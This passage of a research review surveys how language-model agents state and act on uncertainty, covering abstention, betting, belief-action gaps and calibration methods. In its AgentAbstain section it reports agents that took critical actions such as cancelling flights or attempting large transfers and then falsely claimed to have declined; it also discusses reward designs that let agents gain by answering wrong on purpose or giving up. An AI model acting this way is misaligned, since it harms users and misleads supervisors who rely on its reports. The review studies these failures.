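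In the third phase, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. They then added multiples of this difference to the model's activations while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 28% of questions when its activations were left alone, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

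The experiment shows that these activations control abstention, but it is weaker evidence that they represent the chance of being correct. The researchers defined high confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of the abstain option, so the direction they added may partly represent the choice to abstain. Gemma also always picked its most probable option, so a shift in probability from "abstain" to the answers changes its choice almost by definition.

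The fourth phase tested whether models can apply a confidence threshold that someone else sets. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it often abstained when its confidence was well above the threshold. If c is its rescaled confidence, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly 1.80c − 97.6, in percentage points. At 80% confidence, this threshold was only 46%. The model may still have been following the instruction, because the prompt told it to rate its confidence silently, and that rating may have differed from the researchers' rescaled token probability. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

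Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities and question difficulty. This fits Kumaran's later finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In the later work, models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in all eight combinations of model and question set, but the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points.

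### Bets and searches that contradict stated confidence

To abstain, a model only has to withhold an answer. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models would also bet and search in line with their confidence.

In a warm-up test, the models could bet on a fair coin when the market price implied a 25% chance of heads. To maximize expected money, a model with $100 should bet all of it on heads. To maximize the expected logarithm of its money, which penalizes large losses more heavily, it should bet a third. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet exactly the right amount, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side.

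The researchers then used real forecasting questions, for which the models had to supply their own probabilities. They first asked each model for its probability, then showed it the market's probability in a separate prompt and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model chose the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the opposite side more often than not. When the aim was to maximize the logarithm of their money, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

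Seeing the market's probability doesn't easily explain the bets on the wrong side, though it might have changed the models' minds. If a model states 60% and the market's probability is 80%, any compromise between the two is still below 80%, so the better bet is still "no", only smaller. The bets were also fairly stable, with their direction correlating at about 0.9 between the two aims. It seems more likely that the betting prompt led the models to a different judgment from the one they had stated.

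In the search experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool. They were told that the tool gave reliably correct answers and that they should use it only if unsure. Most models searched more often when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate, and it was practically absent for Mistral's verbal confidence. Models sometimes answered without searching even when their confidence was close to zero.

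Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, but this estimate is very noisy because it comes from only seven models, all of which are now old.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes that if a model acts as if it holds a belief, a single number should predict its answers to several different questions reasonably well. The betting results don't meet this standard, because the number that predicts the model's stated probability doesn't predict its bet.

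An action that doesn't match an agent's beliefs isn't always a mistake, so we need to know what the agent was trying to achieve before calling the action inconsistent. In Joshi's chess games, when the model had named at least two possible squares for the secret royal piece, 74% of its captures were on a square it hadn't named. But taking an ordinary piece can also be a good move, so this alone doesn't show that the model ignored its beliefs.

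### Separating what an agent believes from what it wants

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate both in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, running on the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. They analysed 3,194 decisions, each a choice between left, right, up and down.

They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes that read its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They combined the probes' outputs into a probability q(s) for each possible state s. To estimate how much the agent valued each state, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices. Assuming the agent tends to move to states it values more, they looked for the values that made its actual moves most probable.

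Let V(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s. For the action a that the agent chose, the regret is the value it loses compared with an agent that knows the true state and always picks the best action. It has two parts:

belief-action gap = max<sub>a′</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> q(s) V(s, a′) − Σ<sub>s</sub> q(s) V(s, a)

value of knowing the state = Σ<sub>s</sub> q(s) max<sub>a′</sub> V(s, a′) − max<sub>a′</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> q(s) V(s, a′)

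For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the goal is to its right and a 30% chance that it is above, and moving towards the goal is worth 1. Moving right has an expected value of 0.7 and moving up 0.3, while an agent that knew where the goal was would always get 1. If the agent moves up, its regret is 0.7. Of this, 0.4 is the belief-action gap, because the agent's own belief favored moving right. The other 0.3 is the value of knowing the state, which the agent would have lost even if it had moved right.

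The researchers measured these quantities before the model reasoned, by making it choose a move immediately, and again after it had reasoned. The held-out decisions were in states absent from the probes' training data.

| | All decisions: before | After | Held-out decisions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
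| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by 43% across all decisions and by 37% on the held-out ones. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent act more consistently with its beliefs but did not make those beliefs more precise.

But at every step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent had the key, so the agent could be uncertain only about its own reading of the text. The "value of knowing the state" may therefore mostly measure the probes' errors. On held-out states, the share of positions the probes identified exactly fell from 35% before reasoning to 13% after it.

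The values are uncertain too. Those fitted before reasoning predicted only 29% of the agent's held-out moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Those fitted after reasoning predicted 45%. Because the researchers fitted the two sets separately, a regret of 0.1 may not mean the same thing before and after reasoning. Part of the fall in the gap could come from the second set describing the agent better, rather than from the agent using its beliefs better.

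The timing of decisions is easier to interpret. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to make it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and in nearly every case where the model stated a decision in its reasoning, the preference had settled earlier. When the researchers also asked about the state of the grid, the model's uncertainty fell as it neared a decision, but changes in its answers did not consistently explain changes in its preferred move. In three failures they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose it.

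These measurements of the gap between belief and action use probes rather than stated beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap between models' stated beliefs and their actions in games, so imperfect probes don't fully explain the failure to act on beliefs.

### Do agents know when to stop?

An agent with access to a bank account or a booking system sometimes has to decline a task it could carry out. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in one detail, such as a missing piece of information, a broken tool or a record that contradicts another.

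A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A model that ignored the difference between the tasks and acted with probability p would get p(1 − p) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should decline | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
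| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

GPT-5.5 got 52.5% of the pairs right, and GPT-4o, the oldest model, got 33%. Being able to do a task hardly helped a model recognize when it shouldn't do it. If the two abilities were independent, the averages in the table would give about 48% of pairs correct, close to the actual 46%. Models did worst when evidence conflicted (28% of pairs correct) and best when tools were missing (67%).

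Under the decision rule, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. The models showed no sign of this extra caution. Of the tasks they should have declined, they declined 63% of those that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% of those that were only requests for information.

In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it took the critical action and then claimed to have declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten such runs when the task involved changing something. A supervisor who read only the final message would think that no harm had been done. Other agents acted first and noticed the problem afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because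 the simulated account's balance was too low.

It's unclear how much of this comes from ignoring uncertainty. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned evidence of it. But an agent can read a conflicting date without noticing the conflict. Liu and colleagues didn't ask the agents for probabilities, so the agents might have been confidently wrong, or might have had doubts and gone ahead anyway. Asking a copy of the agent, just before the critical action, how likely the action is to be appropriate would help distinguish these two cases.

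### Invented data and unpredictable questions

An agent can also fail to act on uncertainty because something in its context looks like evidence. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions with practically unpredictable answers, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline to answer because nobody could know. Aggarwal counts any probability as a commitment.

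The first experiment used 40 stock-market cases and found that adding data raised commitment sharply. A second experiment used 24 market events and replaced some or all of the numbers with figures from other dates.

| What the model saw | Share of answers that gave a probability |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Question only | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
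| Full panel for a different company | 3.5% |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Small panel | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real numbers | 37.6% |
| Full panel, technical indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, all numbers from another date | 36.8% |

Aggarwal concludes that models commit because the panel looks authoritative, whatever information it contains. But the models could not detect the false numbers, because Aggarwal made each panel internally consistent, so even an ideal forecaster would treat a real panel and a fake one alike. The stronger evidence is that a panel with no predictive value raised commitment at all, though this effect depended heavily on the model. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 4% with the small panel to 63% with the full one, while four models never committed and three did so nearly every time.

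The commitments were also mild. With the full panel in the first experiment, stated probabilities were on average only 7.7 points from 50%, compared with 4.7 points for the bare question. Counting only answers at least 15 points from 50% as commitments lowers the commitment rate from 54% to 7.5%. Telling a client there is a 54% chance of a rise is not obviously worse than declining to answer, and the experiment set no gains or losses that would show which is better. Still, the forecasts were slightly harmful to anyone who relied on them, with a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 for always stating 50%.

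The models could usually recognize that the questions were unpredictable if the prompt made them consider whether they were. When Aggarwal told them to classify each question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. They gave a probability in less than 1% of those cases, and overall commitment fell from 54% to 10%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent reduced commitment only to 48%. The models also correctly answered nearly every question that a panel's data could settle, so they weren't simply misreading the panels.

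### Does it help to put the probability in the prompt?

The models in the betting study did well when a coin was known to be fair, and badly when they had to estimate the probability themselves. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses this strength by estimating the relevant probabilities separately and adding them to the agent's prompt.

The first task is a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box or check one first, but every check multiplies the final reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.7 and one box has an 80% chance of holding the prize, the agent should guess, because guessing earns 0.8 on average and checking first can earn at most 0.7.

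Ding and colleagues say that the agent should check whenever no box has a probability above γ. With three boxes, this isn't always best. If the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% and γ is 0.6, guessing earns 0.50 on average and checking first earns at most 0.48. An agent that always follows their rule can therefore earn slightly less than the best possible average.

The small model Qwen3-8B followed this rule in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting. When it had the probabilities but could not reason, it followed the rule in only 20%. Without the probabilities it did so in 23%, as expected, because the rule requires them. The model therefore needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason to follow the rule reliably.

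In a more realistic test, the model could answer a factual question directly or look it up first, which again reduced the reward. Looking it up is better when

γ · (chance of being right after a search) > (chance of being right without one).

Searching every time gave 58% accuracy, so with γ at 0.5 the model should search if its chance of being right unaided is below 29%. Its raw verbal confidence, with an ECE of 0.618, would have been almost useless for this because it was so inflated that an agent applying the rule would rarely search. Ding and colleagues first recalibrated the confidence on past answers, which reduced the ECE to 0.029, and then put the recalibrated confidence in the prompt.

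| Strategy | Share of questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with probabilities in the prompt | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The improvement from 0.283 to 0.293 is small enough that it may be noise. But the model's choices also responded more to the cost of searching, and it searched more often when that cost was lower.

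In the last experiment, the agent had to work with data files whose format it didn't know. It could first test one feature of the format, such as which character separates the columns, or run its code and see whether it worked. The filenames partly indicated the format, and a small separate model learned to turn them into probabilities. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without these probabilities always ran a test first, even when trying the code carried a smaller penalty. An agent trained with the probabilities in its prompt varied its approach with the penalties, and earned an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the other agent. The benefit shrank gradually as the researchers made the filename model less accurate.

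## What makes agents' stated uncertainty more accurate?

Ding and colleagues made their model's stated confidence far better calibrated by fitting a formula to its past answers, without changing the model. Other methods base the estimate on more information, or train the model to state more accurate confidence. The methods differ in how many known outcomes they need, and in whether they improve the ranking of attempts or only the level of confidence.

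### Correcting the number afterwards

With α = 5 and β = −4, Platt scaling, the rescaling formula described earlier, would turn a stated 90% into 62%, 80% into 50% and 60% into 27%. As long as α is positive, the attempts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Two attempts that were both at 90% would both move to 62%, and a supervisor still couldn't tell which one to check.

Temperature scaling is simpler because it fits only one number, T. It divides the log-odds of each stated probability by T, which can move confidence towards 50% but never past it. This is a serious limitation when success is rare. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, applied it to agents' token probabilities on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the success rate was about 10%, judging by their published scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.686 to 0.436.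 Platt scaling can move confidence below 50% because β shifts every estimate.

Both formulas need outcomes from similar tasks. They also need outcomes from similar points in a task, as Lin and colleagues found when they recalibrated all steps together.

### A guarantee instead of a probability

Conformal prediction replaces a single probability with a list of options, long enough to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should consult a human. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

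1. A language model proposes possible next actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human.

In one example, a user tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has two bowls on it. The model gives the plastic bowl 44% and the metal one 41%. Both are above the threshold of 21%, so the robot asks the user which one to use.

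The threshold comes from past cases with known answers. Suppose there are 99 of them, and the user wants the list to contain the right option 85% of the time. The system sorts the cases by the probability the model gave the right option, and uses the 85th highest as the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is an 85% chance that its right option reaches the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a worse model produces longer lists and more questions. In a kitchen task, the robot asked for help 67% of the time with PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5.

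The argument applies when the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The steps of one task are not exchangeable, because what the robot sees at step 2 depends on what it did at step 1. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a whole task as one case and scored it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole task, provided the human always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen actions. They tested this on a robot arm sorting three toy food items, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials but asked for help in 92% of them.

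Longer tasks make this much harder. If errors at different steps were independent, 85% coverage of a whole task would require about 95% at each of three steps, but 99.7% at each of 50. With 50 steps, the threshold would have to be so low that the agent would ask for help almost constantly. Someone would also have to label a correct action at every step of every calibration task, and each of those tasks would count as only one case.

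Later work has mostly applied conformal prediction to discussions between language models. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions with four or ten options, and notes that the guarantee holds on average across questions, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of question than for others. *Consilience* (2026) tries each possible next move on a frozen copy of the discussion and accepts moves that are close to the best one, but it judges them only by the improvement after one step. Lin and colleagues list guarantees for whole trajectories as an open problem. Statisticians have conformal methods for data that drift over time, but an agent's own actions cause much of the drift.

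### Using the record of the whole attempt

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimates the probability that a finished attempt succeeded. It uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens, summarized in 48 features of four kinds:

- how the token probabilities change from step to step
- how much they vary within a step
- their values at the first and last steps
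- the number of steps and the length of the output

A logistic regression turns these features into a probability. One version keeps all 48 features and another drops those that add little. The researchers chose a simple model because labelled attempts are expensive. When trained on 100 to 400 attempts from one benchmark, the regression had a lower average error than neural networks and varied less between runs.

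They tested it on seven sets of questions and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants that often require long plans and several tools. The agents could run code and search the web. The table compares verbal confidence, final-step token probabilities after temperature scaling, and the reduced version of HTC, in that order.

| Benchmark | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 / 0.071 / 0.068 | 0.196 / 0.178 / 0.140 | 0.655 / 0.698 / 0.752 |
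| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 / 0.139 / 0.102 | 0.523 / 0.258 / 0.213 | 0.593 / 0.610 / 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 / 0.436 / 0.031 | 0.531 / 0.278 / 0.090 | 0.614 / 0.628 / 0.644 |

The ECE of 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam is probably the least informative result, although it looks like the best. If the agents succeed about 10% of the time, always forecasting 10% would give a Brier score of 0.09, the same as HTC's. On the other two benchmarks, HTC ranked attempts clearly better than the alternatives, so it learned more than the overall success rate.

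The transfer experiments show an even clearer difference between level and ranking. After training on MMLU-Pro, a set of mostly academic questions, HTC ranked attempts at Humanity's Last Exam as well as a version trained on that exam (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644). But its ECE was 0.504, against 0.031 for the version trained on the exam, presumably because its confidence still reflected the success rate on the easier questions. A modest number of outcomes from the new benchmark might have fixed this. Transfer from SimpleQA to HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, needed no correction, while transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA damaged both the level and the ranking.

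Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained one version on all seven sets of questions and applied it to GAIA, the closest of the eight benchmarks to long agent work. It had a lower ECE than a version trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142). I would not call it a universal calibrator yet, because its Brier score was 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%, and its AUROC was lower than that of the GAIA-trained version (0.647 against 0.686).

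HTC also needs token probabilities, and it scores an attempt only once it is over.

### Evidence from tools, and from the agent's own doubts

An agent's confidence also depends on the evidence it collects, and more evidence doesn't always make that confidence more accurate. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that the small model Qwen2.5-3B got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training to use web search. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 89% after training to run code.

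Their explanation is that a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, while faulty code often produces an error message. This is plausible, but the search questions were all factual and the code questions were all mathematical, so the difference may come partly from the type of question.

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, feed the agent's own doubts back to it. Their method, AUQ, is the one that did worse than restarting in Li and colleagues' comparison. With every action, the agent states its confidence and explains what it is unsure about, and both stay in its memory. If confidence is below a threshold, usually between 80% and 100%, the agent reconsiders the action three times in parallel, with an instruction to address the doubts it listed. Each candidate action a then gets the score

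S(a) = (1/N) Σ c<sub>k</sub>,

where N is the number of samples and the sum covers the confidence c<sub>k</sub> of those that chose a. If two samples choose one action with 60% and 70% confidence and the third chooses another with 95%, the scores are 0.43 and 0.32, so the agent takes the first action. If the best score is still below the threshold, an agent that has been working from a shortened history reloads the full one and tries again.

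The table gives results for ALFWorld tasks of up to 50 steps. The last three columns score the confidence stated at the final step.

| Version | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.258 | 0.913 |
| Several samples and a vote | 69.5% | 0.185 | 0.224 | 0.948 |
| Doubts kept in memory | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.220 | 0.963 |
| Reconsideration only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.958 |
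| Both (AUQ) | 74.3% | 0.174 | 0.218 | 0.968 |

Keeping the doubts in memory improved calibration most, and reconsidering improved success most. The AUROC was high even for the ordinary agent, because by the last step an agent can usually tell whether it has finished. The confidence levels were still poorly calibrated. Always forecasting AUQ's success rate of 74.3% would give a Brier score of 0.191, better than AUQ's 0.218, so recalibration should help.

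Reconsidering also has a drawback, because it raised confidence more in failed attempts than in successful ones. This is partly because successful attempts often started with high confidence and had less room to rise, but Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also found agents talking themselves into a mistaken plan. Unless the agent looks something up, a second round of thought adds no evidence about the environment. Prompting a reviewer to search for bugs and using separate programs for Bayesian updating, both covered earlier, do change the evidence or how it is used.

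### Rewarding honest probabilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct answer and ignores its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)².

If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

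p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

As in the Trajectory Proper Score, the squared gap makes the honest probability the best one to state. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 70% likely to be right | 70% | 0.49 |
| 70% likely to be right | 95% | 0.43 |
| 40% likely to be right | 40% | 0.16 |
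| Wrong on purpose | 0% | 0 |

With a logarithmic penalty, an agent could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0.

With Qwen2.5-7B on a modified HotpotQA, the new reward reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 compared with ordinary training, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% against 63.0%). AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, which recalibration can't achieve. On six other question sets, ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. All of these tests used single answers without tools.

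Xuan and colleagues applied the same reward to agents that search for short factual answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on one of their benchmarks:

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Correctness only, then temperature scaling | 43.1% | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Correctness minus full Brier penalty | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
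| Correctness minus one third of the penalty | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

With the full penalty, accuracy fell by half. The formula above suggests why. When p is small, p² is almost flat, so raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. When success is unlikely, an agent that gives up and states 0% earns almost as much as one that tries. The high AUROC may come partly from questions on which the agent gave up.

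The separated reward prevents this by giving at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. If its two calibration terms have the same weight β, the expected reward is p + β[p² − (q − p)²]. This is still highest when the agent states its true chance of success (q = p), and a higher p always increases it. But in nearly all the reported tests of this reward, the ECE and the Brier score were almost equal, as happens when an agent states mostly numbers near 0 or 100%. The agent may have learned to judge its answers right or wrong more than to give graded probabilities.

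This kind of training also depends on the confidence values the model states at the start. The usual algorithm samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the algorithm can learn only from confidence values that appear in the samples. If every response states 95%, for example, it cannot reinforce one that states 40%.

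### Calibration rewards for whole tasks

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends the reward to tasks with many steps. A Qwen2.5-7B agent attempted each ALFWorld training task six times and stated its confidence at every step. Each stated confidence c earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The study tested four variants, each with an extra term to keep confidence away from the extremes or to spread it out.

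ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while the success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from the agents learning how rare success was. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and a constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054. Over the first three steps, they scored 0.137 to 0.157, and a constant forecast would have scored 0.161, so their early forecasts were only slightly informative.

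The confidence ranking also improved. Pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the success rate among the most confident tenth of these steps rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training that rewarded only task success and answer format had no such effect. But the agent had mainly learned to recognise hard tasks, and within-task AUROC did not improve in ALFWorld.

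In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, it did improve early on, by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three, but not over the whole attempt. The first-step result is surprising because all attempts at a task look identical until the agent picks its first action. Its confidence interval is 0.11 to 0.43, so the result needs to be replicated.

The study also trained agents on recorded attempts, where the exact form of the penalty hardly mattered. On WebShop, six versions of the penalty gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a penalty. However, a simple predictor based on step number and output length beat the trained agent's confidence in two of the three environments.

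### Teaching a model to state what sampling or probes reveal

If repeated samples or probes give better estimates than a model states, one could train the model to state those estimates. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this in a preregistered experiment with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each trivia question ten times, and the number of correct answers set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false facts.

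Training on the filtered examples lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model learned to state about 95% confidence every time.

In an unplanned second attempt, the researcher kept all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. When the researcher shuffled the targets between questions, AUROC stayed at 0.501, so the model had learned something about which questions it could answer. But its stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%, and its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training.

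The study compares this with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. That figure is based on how many samples were correct, which requires the answer key, so it is not a fair upper limit. A model that could only check whether its samples agreed would not do as well.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) trains an outside predictor and leaves the model's own statements unchanged. A probe first learns to estimate whether an answer is right from activations recorded after the model has answered. A second predictor then learns to predict the probe's estimates from activations recorded before the answer. An estimate such as 70% is a less noisy training target than a "right" or "wrong" label. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five open models.

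| Questions | Ordinary probe before the answer | Distilled predictor before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The distilled predictor closes more than half of the gap in these averages without generating an answer. It beat an ordinary probe with as few as 25 training examples, although the probe that supplied its targets had learned from the full set of labelled answers. It also worked on new benchmarks of the same kind, but much less well on benchmarks of a different kind. Kale leaves agents to future work, but an agent version could train a predictor at step 5 to match one that reads the finished attempt.

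### Where the outcomes would come from

| Method | Longest tasks in these tests | Known outcomes it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Platt or temperature scaling | Up to 50 steps | Results of similar tasks |
| Conformal prediction (KnowNo) | Short robot tasks | A correct action for every step |
| HTC | Questions with tools, and GAIA | Results of a few hundred attempts |
| AUQ | Up to 50 steps | Only enough to choose a threshold |
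| Calibration rewards | Multi-step household tasks and text games | A result for every training attempt |
| Training on sampled confidence | Single answers | Ten marked answers per question |
| Future confidence distillation | Single answers | Marked answers for the first probe |

In all these tests, the outcome was known by the end of the attempt. Consequences that appear days later are harder to learn from, because someone has to trace them back to the action that caused them. Serious ones are also rare. If 1% of deletions eventually cause a loss, a company with records of 500 deletions would have about five losses to learn from. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would then be roughly 0.3% to 2.3%, and working out which deletions were risky would be harder still.

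Developers can get some outcomes sooner by running actions in test copies of a system and checking what breaks. HTC's failed transfer to Humanity's Last Exam suggests that a predictor trained this way could rank real cases well and still be far off on how often things go wrong. It would need at least some real outcomes to correct its predicted failure rate.
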